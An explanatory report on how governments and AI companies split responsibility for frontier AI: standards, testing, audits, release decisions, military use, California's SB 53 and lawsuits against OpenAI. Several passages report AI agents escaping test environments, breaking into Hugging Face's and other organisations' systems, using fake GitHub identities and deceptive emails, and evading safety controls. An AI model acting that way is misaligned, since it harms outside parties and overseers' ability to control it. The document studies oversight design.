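# How governments and companies should divide responsibility for frontier AI: standards, testing, inspection, release and military use

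## What is being divided between governments and AI companies?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI train. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined it early on as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition uses "could" because nobody can reliably predict which new model will have such a capability, and many precautions only make sense if taken before anyone knows.

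They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a law. Legislators have mostly used numerical thresholds instead. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Officials can check a number like that, but it is an imperfect proxy for danger because better data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out.

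Most frontier developers are American, and *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (Slaughter and May, 2026) notes that the United States has no single comprehensive federal law on AI. It relies instead on companies' own policies, promises made at the White House, agreements with federal testers, presidential orders and a handful of state laws. People who want more oversight can still disagree about who should provide it. At a Washington panel on 1 December 2026, a Utah state legislator, the head of a tech trade group and a privacy advocate agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed about how much of the authority should be federal (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

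### The jobs

"Regulating AI" covers several jobs, which different bodies can do. Take a model that may be able to break into computer networks. Somebody has to make a binding rule, for instance that a developer must test for that ability before selling the model. The rule is unlikely to define a proper test, so somebody also has to write a technical standard that specifies which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has, and what score obliges the developer to add protections. A standard is a stated requirement for judging a model or a company's conduct, and it is binding only if a law or contract makes it so. Many developers have written their own standards in published documents called frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

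The next step is evaluation, which tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. In this example, the evaluators would put the model on a practice network and see how far it gets. An evaluation done before the model goes on sale is called a pre-deployment evaluation. An audit checks whether the company ran the tests it promised, described the results truthfully and acted on them. A company could pass its audit with a very dangerous model, or fail with a harmless one.

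Someone must also decide whether to release the model, weighing the test results against the benefits of selling it and, in practice, against what competitors are about to sell. Someone must enforce the rules with fines, lawsuits or orders when a company breaks them. Anderljung and colleagues grouped most of these tasks under three headings: setting standards, giving regulators visibility, and ensuring compliance. These headings cover what regulation needs, but the last one includes both the power to penalize violations and a possible power to license releases. Much of the current debate is about whether those powers should exist and who should have them.

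Military use is a separate responsibility, because an army may want a model for the very ability that makes it dangerous to sell. Military doctrine is the armed forces' official guidance on how they fight, including when and how they may use a tool and who must make that decision. In June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, controllable and used within the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Doctrine would have to be much more specific than this memorandum, down to what a commander may delegate to a machine. Developers can also influence military use by writing their usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with their models, into military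 contracts. This practice led to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### The actors, and what each of them has

A developer has the model and specialists who know how they trained it, which tests they have run, and how to draw out abilities that a casual user would never find. Outsiders see only what the company lets them see. The company's board of directors can overrule its managers, but the board ordinarily owes its duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the public.

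Governments can compel, which no company can do to its rivals. They also hold knowledge that most of a developer's staff may not see: intelligence on what hostile states are doing, and enough about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to judge whether a model's advice on building one would work. The main civilian testing body in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), draws on that knowledge. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its remit, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes leading unclassified evaluations and working out test methods with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies. (The new name follows an order of September 2026 in which Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence"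 for "artificial intelligence". NIST's own page still uses both.)

Governments also have a public mandate, and a fairly recent one on AI. In one exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But voters can hold officials accountable only for what they can see. In August the administration agreed with the leading companies on a framework for reviewing new models and did not plan to publish it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

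Governments and companies each have information the other needs. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which developers may hand over models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Without that cooperation, its testers would be measuring the safeguards as much as the model. Companies, in turn, don't have access to some government information. The National Security Agency (NSA), which does the government's electronic spying, uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" for federal review, so even a developer that knows its model thoroughly may not know the threshold. Sharing information also carries a risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive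 model details and threat data could become a target for attackers.

"The government" is several actors here. Nolan reported that an assortment of administration officials, rather than a single agency, was to run the federal review. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what listed companies tell investors. In October Trump put four officials, including the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman, in charge of coordinating federal policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Congress and the state legislatures pass laws. Courts interpret them and settle disputes, but only when somebody brings a case. The armed forces know what a weapon is for and what happens when it fails, and they are also customers of the AI companies.

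Private evaluators are third parties, either companies or nonprofits, that test models for developers or governments. They bring specialist skill and some independence. How independent they are depends on who pays them and who controls their access to the models, which is often the developer.

### Promises, contracts, orders and statutes

Two arrangements with similar terms can have very different consequences if a party withdraws. Most current American arrangements are voluntary commitments, contracts or executive orders rather than statutes.

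A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company can withdraw and that no official can enforce merely because the company made it. President Biden obtained a set of these commitments from AI companies in 2023, and President Trump obtained another, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from six companies in September 2026. Breaking a commitment may still be expensive. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points to lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices, and to SEC action if a public company's departure from its commitment amounts to a material misrepresentation. It also predicts that commitments will spread to companies that never signed them, as customers copy them into contracts and as courts and insurers come to see them as ordinary care.

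A contract binds only the parties who sign it. When a government department buys access to a model, the terms of sale can limit what it does with the model, and either side can sue over a breach. The CAISI agreements are weaker. Both parties sign them, but NIST describes them as voluntary, and their terms can change with political priorities. MeriTalk reported in *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The Congressional Research Service observed that the earlier agreements did not let the public see the testing and did not include every frontier company.

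An executive order is an instruction from the president to the people who work for him, and it can get agencies to act within weeks. It cannot impose a duty on a private company unless the Constitution or Congress has given the president the power to do so. Trump kept well inside this limit in Executive Order 14409, on voluntary pre-release review, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He stated that the relevant section does not authorize mandatory licensing and that the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. A president can also easily rescind an earlier order, as Trump did on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, with the main AI order Biden had signed in October 2023.

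The executive can act abruptly, without a new AI statute, where existing law gives it the power. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive telling Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off all users, saying it could not verify nationality in real time, as Slaughter and May recount. The directive was one of Washington's most forceful actions against a frontier developer that year.

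A statute binds everyone it covers, whether they agreed or not, until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. In the United States, the statutes for frontier developers come from the states, and Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the main examples. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's law covers only internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

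Even these are not secure, because Congress can override state law by passing a federal law on the same matter (preemption). As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on audits, incident reporting and risk transparency. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. The pending federal proposals also differ on who should get the new powers. Crowell & Moring describe one that would let the commerce secretary suspend a model, another that would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown, and a third that would put NIST in charge of testing.

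### Who does what in December 2026

The European Union passed a law, the AI Act of 2024, which the European Commission enforces against developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Britain has no equivalent law. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests models that developers agree to provide.

| Job | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Making binding rules | State legislatures; no comprehensive federal law | EU: Parliament and Council, in the AI Act. UK: no frontier AI statute |
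| Writing technical standards | Developers; NIST and CAISI, for voluntary use | EU: code of practice under the AI Act. UK: developers |
| Testing models | Developers and private evaluators; federal agencies by agreement | EU: developers; AI Office may test. UK: developers; UK AISI by agreement |
| Auditing companies | Auditors whom developers hire; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 | EU: Commission may demand documents. UK: no compulsory audit |
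| Deciding on release | Developers; one federal intervention through export controls | EU: developers; Commission may order withdrawal. UK: developers |
| Enforcing | State attorneys general, FTC, SEC, courts | EU: Commission. UK: existing regulators, under general law |
| Directing military use | President and Pentagon; suppliers through contract terms | EU: national governments. UK: Ministry of Defence |

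An American developer can therefore write its own standard, run the test, pay the auditor and decide whether to release the model. The auditing row also describes a recent arrangement. The Accord's signatories agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The question became urgent in 2026 because models had become good enough at hacking to break into systems without authorisation. By early August, Nolan reported, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had breached another organisation's systems during safety testing. In Meta's case, a private evaluator, Irregular, had misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access. In July tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people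 and organisations, including the use of fake GitHub identities and deceptive emails. All 19 stemmed from a few connected behaviours. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and had switched off key cyber safeguards.

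## What principles decide who should do which job?

Whether one company should write the standard, run the tests and decide on release depends on what qualifies anyone for those jobs. Writers on AI governance give roughly five answers: give a job to whoever has the knowledge to do it, leave choices about values to people the public can remove, let nobody judge their own work, give responsibility to whoever has control, and bind both governments and companies by published rules. Each is hard to object to on its own, but following one often means breaking another.

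### The five principles

The usual argument for leaving jobs with developers is their knowledge of the models. They will normally be the first to see a dangerous ability in a model, and can act before it spreads. But governments and customers also have some of the relevant knowledge. For example, a hospital that plans to use the model knows what a wrong answer could do to a patient.

Other questions are about values rather than knowledge. Suppose everyone agreed that a model would speed up drug research and had a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Skill in training models doesn't tell anyone whether that trade is acceptable. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want elected legislators to act, under rules that give civil society and the people affected by AI a say. Voters can remove legislators, but not a developer's chief scientist. In practice,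 value choices are hard to separate from technical ones. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that a low threshold for stopping a model disrupts safe work, while a high one lets danger through. An engineer who sets that threshold is therefore making a value choice about which error is more acceptable.

The rule against judging one's own work has the best evidence behind it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes two cases in which US authorities at first let organisations assess themselves. Federal health officials relied mainly on self-assessments to check whether hospitals and insurers protected patient records under HIPAA, the health privacy law. When they began auditing a sample, they found widespread violations. The Defense Department let contractors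 vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found missing safeguards, including multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity beyond a password). It now requires outside assessments for many contractors. These failures need not have involved dishonesty, since Mitch and colleagues found that well-intentioned organisations also fall short when nobody checks. Both cases, though, concern compliance with a known rule, which is easier to check than whether a new model is dangerous.

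People have too little reason to be careful when others bear the consequences of their decisions, and those held responsible for decisions they didn't control can do little to improve them. The second problem seems common. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) recommends listing the party responsible for each harm and naming an agency to answer for diffuse harms. In the seven harms it records, offenders faced enforcement, while the government agencies that deployed AI faced recommendations.

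That asymmetry is one reason to bind the state too. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients by automatically averaging their incomes, a method that a Royal Commission found unlawful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites researchers who blame the failure partly on the lack of published criteria that anyone could use to check a decision. *Between Niti and Nyaya* proposes letting affected people enforce an agency's duties through a complaint or a lawsuit. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a decision record for every government or military programme that deploys frontier systems. Officials could classify a record's contents but not its existence.

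The Trump administration's unpublished framework for reviewing new models does badly by this standard. There is a real argument for some secrecy, however. Publishing a test can help a developer train a model to pass it. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that publishing who holds which power can show outsiders where to apply pressure.

### Knowledge against independence

The people who can examine a frontier model have often worked, or will soon work, for a frontier developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that this applies to the outside supervisor they propose. They take their test of independence from NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts' lives. The supervisor could have both and still need the developer's staff to explain what a test result means.

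Shifting a job towards industry experts may produce rules that are too lenient, while shifting it towards independent officials may leave outdated rules in place. Mitch and colleagues report that cybersecurity standards written by an electricity industry body did not fully cover the best practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing or updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants found the standards no longer relevant.

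Industry and government can divide the job of setting standards. In the electricity sector, an industry group called NERC wrote voluntary reliability standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. NERC itself asked for legal backing, which Congress provided in 2005, and the federal government began approving and enforcing standards that the industry had drafted. This arrangement uses the industry's knowledge but gives the government the final decision. It works only if the approving agency has enough expertise of its own to notice what the industry left out.

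Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest further precautions for an AI supervisor: technical advice from outside the developer, declared interests, a cooling-off period before staff move between the developer and the supervisor, and publication of every limit on the supervisor's access. They claim only that these rules would reduce the supervisor's dependence on the developer and make it easier to see.

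Independence can also conflict with public control. Barring companies from dismissing a supervisor protects the supervisor's judgement, but it may also leave voters with no control over the supervisor. That matters little if the job is to report whether a test was sound, but much more if it includes deciding how much risk the public should bear.

### Why a careful developer can still make the wrong choice

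Outside control can be justified even when developers are careful and well informed. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model earns its developer $2 billion and is worth $4 billion to society as a whole, including the developer's share. The release also has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and the developer has only $50 billion with which to pay for it.

| Invented figures, in billions of dollars | Developer | Society |
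|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | 2 | 4 |
| Loss if the disaster happens | 50 | 500 |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | 0.5 | 5 |
| Expected result of release | +1.5 | −1 |
| Release pays if the chance is below | 4% | 0.8% |

The developer releases the model because its gain of 2 billion exceeds its expected loss of 0.5 billion. Society would be better off without the release because its gain of 4 billion is less than its expected loss of 5 billion. Both calculations are correct and use the same probability of disaster. For any model with a chance of disaster between 0.8% and 4%, the developer profits on average from a release that makes society worse off on average.

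Mitch and colleagues argue for compulsory AI security rules on the same grounds: the public would bear most of the harm if someone stole or misused a powerful model, so developers have too little reason to invest in preventing it. Competition makes this worse. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* warns of a "race to the bottom" in which some firms cut corners for profit and the rest of society bears the harm. A developer that holds back alone may also achieve little if a rival releases a similar model a month later.

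Changing the liability rules would not be enough to solve the problem, because this developer has only 50 billion dollars and no court can collect more than that. If the developer had to pay for all 500 billion dollars of harm, and could, it would release only models with less than a 0.4% chance of disaster. That is stricter than society's limit of 0.8%, because the developer would bear all of the harm but receive half of the benefit. The two limits would match if the developer paid for half of the harm, or 250 billion dollars, which is still more than it has. Somebody else, such as an insurer, would have to guarantee the debt, or somebody other than the developer would have to control the release.

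The state is the obvious candidate to decide whether to release the model because, with accurate information, it would block the release and spare society an expected loss of 1 billion dollars. But if the state believes the chance of disaster is 1% when it is actually 0.5%, the expected harm is only 2.5 billion dollars, and the state blocks a release that would be worth 1.5 billion to society. In that case, the developer's selfish choice to release the model would have been better.

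Extending the example shows how accurate the state's judgement needs to be. Suppose there are many such models, half with a 1% chance of disaster and half with a 0.5% chance. Developers would release them all, for an average gain to society of $0.25 billion per model. An agency that sorted them perfectly would release only the safer half and raise the average to $0.75 billion. An agency that decided by tossing a coin would reduce it to $0.125 billion. The agency must classify more than 60% of each kind correctly to improve on leaving the decision to developers, and the cost and delay of the review would raise that threshold.

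Officials also have interests of their own. One who expects the blame for a disaster but little credit for a useful product might count only 1 billion of the 4 billion dollars in benefits. That official would block anything with more than a 0.2% chance of disaster, including the safer models that society should want. Another might value announcing a national triumph before an election as much as 2 billion dollars of public benefit. That official would count 6 billion in benefits and approve the original model despite its 5 billion in expected harm. Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates, can have the same effect. All of these cases are reasons to limit officials' discretion in advance.

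The real figures are much less certain than these. Mitch and colleagues observe that, unlike with nuclear plants, there is little precedent for how a security failure at an AI developer could seriously harm society. The example is therefore a good reason to have someone check the developer's judgement, but a weaker reason to trust any particular agency with the final decision.

### RAND's four models

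Mitch and colleagues ask how to keep frontier models secure against theft, misuse and tampering, a narrower subject than AI safety as a whole. They compared US regimes that make private organisations protect dangerous materials or sensitive data, in fields from nuclear power to payment cards. They count seven regimes, although their overview lists eight. In early 2025 they also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, relatively few of whom worked at AI developers at the time.

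They conclude that a regime needs a capable leader, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement, and that weakness in any of these leaves gaps. A government can be given the right job and still lack the staff or legal powers to do it. HIPAA covers more than a million health care organisations, yet the number of federal investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and data breaches rose. The chemical plant programme lost its enforcement powers in 2023, when Congress let the underlying law expire.

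From these cases they developed four models for AI, which divide the work as follows.

| Model | Who writes the requirements | Who checks | Who enforces | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department, drawing on NIST standards | Government inspectors and hacking teams | The regulator, through fines, suspensions and publicity | Every developer above a computing threshold |
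| Authorisation for federal use | An office that already approves cloud services for federal agencies | Accredited outside assessors, then the office | The office, by withdrawing authorisation | Developers whose models federal agencies use |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers and security experts | Outside auditors whom the consortium accredits | The consortium, by withdrawing certification and publishing failures | Developers that join |
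| Self-regulation with collaboration | NIST with industry, for voluntary use | Developers, with government help if they want it | Nobody, apart from customers and investors | Nobody |

In the government-enforced model, Congress would turn CAISI from a voluntary testing partner into a regulator. The president would appoint a five-member board, subject to Senate confirmation, to set the computing thresholds and oversee major decisions. The government would try to break into the systems of developers of the largest models, while developers of the smallest would register their models and certify themselves. This model does well on independence and public control but less well on knowledge, since Mitch and colleagues doubt that the government has the expertise to keep requirements current.

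Fines alone might not change much in this model. Mitch and colleagues suggest that penalties for the worst violations could start at 10 million dollars and grow by 5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. Even without the cap, the fines would take 398 days to reach the 2 billion dollars the developer earns in the invented example. The regulator's power to suspend training or deployment would be a far stronger deterrent.

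The federal-use model relies on the government's power as a customer. It could start sooner because it would build on existing purchasing rules, but a developer could avoid it by not selling to the government. The developer would also choose its own assessor from an accredited list, which is part of the wider problem of who pays auditors.

The industry consortium has the opposite strengths to the government regulator. Its members know the technology, and they may take rules they helped write more seriously than imposed rules, which firms can reduce to a checklist. But the consortium can't make anyone join, so it has a reason to keep its requirements easy. Government representatives would attend but not vote.

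Under the fourth model, the government would share intelligence about threats, help to screen employees and offer to test a developer's defences. An essay in City Journal calls self-regulation the approach most likely to produce sensible measures. This model places no new burden on companies, but it leaves the decision with the developer, whose incentives are skewed, as the example above shows.

Mitch and colleagues rate the government-enforced model best for security and worst for burden on industry, and the collaborative model the reverse. These ratings are judgements about design. They could not conclude which kind of regime works best, because too little public data existed on how secure the regulated organisations actually were. They advise choosing according to how dangerous frontier AI is likely to become, with strict government rules if it could be catastrophic and lighter arrangements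 if not. The choice of model therefore depends on how much risk to accept under uncertainty, and the second principle leaves such decisions to people the public can remove.

### Who should have the final say?

Wang separates two decisions that arguments about AI often treat as one. The first is whether to release a model or give it access to dangerous tools. The second is whether a particular AI system should take a particular action, such as sending a confidential file to an outside law firm. Wang gives the first decision to the provider, meaning the developer or another upstream authority, because the provider sees dangerous abilities earliest, and the second to the deployer, the organisation using the system.

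In the law-firm case, for example, the provider can train its model to be careful with confidential files, but it doesn't know whether this firm is an approved recipient, whether the account is a personal one, or who must sign off on the transfer. The deployer knows these things and will have to answer for a mistake. Where the model's general danger and the local consequences both matter, Wang wants the provider and the deployer each to have control.

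Wang scores the deployer's and the provider's authority on six criteria, including whether the decision-maker bears the consequences and understands the local context. The deployer does better on five, and the provider only on seeing frontier risks early. Two of the criteria favour this conclusion from the start, because they reward an approval record that works across different vendors' software and survives later scrutiny. Those are the main features of Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, the scheme Wang recommends. Wang acknowledges that closeness to this scheme may have biased the analysis.

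A bigger problem is that Wang's strongest argument for giving deployers authority counts against letting developers decide on release. If authority should belong to whoever bears the consequences, a developer that can pay for only a tenth of a disaster's damage is a poor choice. Wang accepts that governments may reasonably impose duties on providers, but bases the provider's authority only on what the provider knows. Deployers do not bear all the consequences either. If a hospital's system gives harmful advice, the hospital may face a lawsuit, but the patient is the one injured. Deployers may also miss hidden flaws in a model, which Wang would address by having providers disclose more.

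Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone whether to release a model. They define control as the ability of identifiable people, who have something to lose if they fail to act, to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time. By this definition, an evaluator who can only warn or publish doesn't have control. They ask every developer to answer three questions publicly: who inside the organization can say no, who outside it checks the decision and can act if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

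To answer the first question, they propose assigning a named person to every consequential decision and recording the evidence and any challenge made beforehand. For the second, they propose a supervisor inside each developer who could halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or releasing a model above a set capability. Developers would pay into a common fund so that none paid its own supervisor directly. The supervisor could escalate a concern to a senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step.

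For the third, developers would publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to state in advance which checks it must finish before the next step. They do not claim that checking must be faster than building. They cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its significance until an audit two months later.

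The plan starts with publication, which a developer can do alone. A contract giving the supervisor its power to stop things would come next, followed by a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues support this order with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, and say nearly all of them began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. The evidence is weaker than fifty examples might seem, because they chose mechanisms that survived long enough to become familiar, so the list can't show how many similar attempts failed. They call the analogies principles, not proof. Three of the researchers also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

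Naming an individual official or manager could also make that person defensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge the quality of the decision rather than its outcome, which helps but requires reviewers who can tell a reasonable gamble from a careless one.

The contract may also fail when it matters most. A developer that could lose years of work by stopping might withdraw, or move the work to a country where the contract doesn't apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and say that lasting oversight will need a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions. They would also delay the contract's binding stops until enough developers had signed, so that the first to join did not fall behind the rest. Until then, the public could see that a developer had exceeded its own limit,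 but nobody outside the company could force it to stop.

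## Who should write the safety standards?

Frontier developers usually write the safety limits they promise not to cross. Laws in California and New York build on this practice by requiring developers to publish and follow their own frontier safety frameworks. The European Union asked outside experts to draft a common code, with companies taking part. In November 2026, advisers to California's governor recommended that the state set baseline standards that bind every developer.

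### What California requires

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI bill written by state senator Scott Wiener. Newsom also convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) under the motto "trust but verify". Wiener also wrote the bill that followed, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it as much narrower than SB 1047, and it left out the earlier bill's section on outside audits. Wiener predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

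California's frontier AI law has applied since January 2026, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes its duties. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If the company and its affiliates together also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

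A large developer must write and publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, what protections it then applies, and how it takes account of national and international standards. It must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, it publishes a transparency report on the model's abilities, its limitations and the results of the safety assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

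Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a large developer fails to publish or report, or makes materially false statements about its compliance, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Employees can sue if the company punishes them for raising concerns.

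None of these duties sets a level of safety. The law requires a company to state its thresholds, but a company that chose very high ones and truthfully reported that its models fell below them would comply. Pressure to choose sensible thresholds has to come from outsiders, who see only what the company publishes. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, by Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, identifies this weakness in a similar disclosure rule that OpenAI proposed for federal law in June 2026. The company would write the framework, write the report and decide what to black out as a trade secret or security risk. The annual audit that OpenAI also proposed would check whether the company followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan proposes requiring companies to file a confidential full version with a regulator and designating someone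 to settle disputes over the blacked-out parts.

California also made the law's terms hard to change. Earlier drafts let the attorney general revise key definitions by regulation, but under the final version the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This restriction mattered within months, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, though the attack might have qualified on another ground, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. In September, Newsom asked for advice on extending the definition to loss-of-control incidents like this one, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

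### The first year

When California passed SB 53, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented it as a blueprint for transparency measures that would generate evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), from the same think tank, the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma": legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know while the government checks their claims.

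The study's clearest finding is that AI risks materialised faster that year than the rules were settled. Models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, while California still had to make basic choices, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human input. They call SB 53 a critical first step, but they wrote the study as a guide to implementing the law, so it is weak evidence on whether the law has made any developer more careful.

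The study justifies letting companies design their own practices by pointing out that they hold much of the technical expertise. Its contributors' careers show how small the pool of experts is. By the time the study appeared, one writer had joined Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser had joined OpenAI. The study discloses all three moves.

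There is even less evidence from New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both this act and SB 53 require developers to publish a safety framework and an evaluation of each frontier model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic supported both laws but now considers transparency alone insufficient.

### Can a court hold a company to its own words?

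On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the testing that led to the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings its claims under two laws that are not specific to AI, rather than under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

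The first claim partly measures OpenAI's conduct against its own statements. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it broke its own internal policies and pressed on despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Those assurances and policies go well beyond a published safety framework. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. Bonta argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. A judge who accepted that argument would in effect set a minimum standard for testing, though only for one company and after the event.

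If deception were the only claim available, a developer could protect itself by promising less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but it doesn't stop them from writing a vague one. The nuisance claim would apply even to a company that had promised nothing. Its drawback is that a developer can't know in advance what a judge will consider unsafe.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on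 any of the allegations.

Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. The court orders he wants could cost OpenAI far more, because they would make it change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted documents. If that is accurate, the state still lacked the information it most wanted after a year of compulsory transparency.

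Private groups have used the same general law, since SB 53 doesn't let them sue over a developer's safety duties. Four days before Bonta, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the companies' own warnings against them, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the harm they predict.

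### The Joint Commitment

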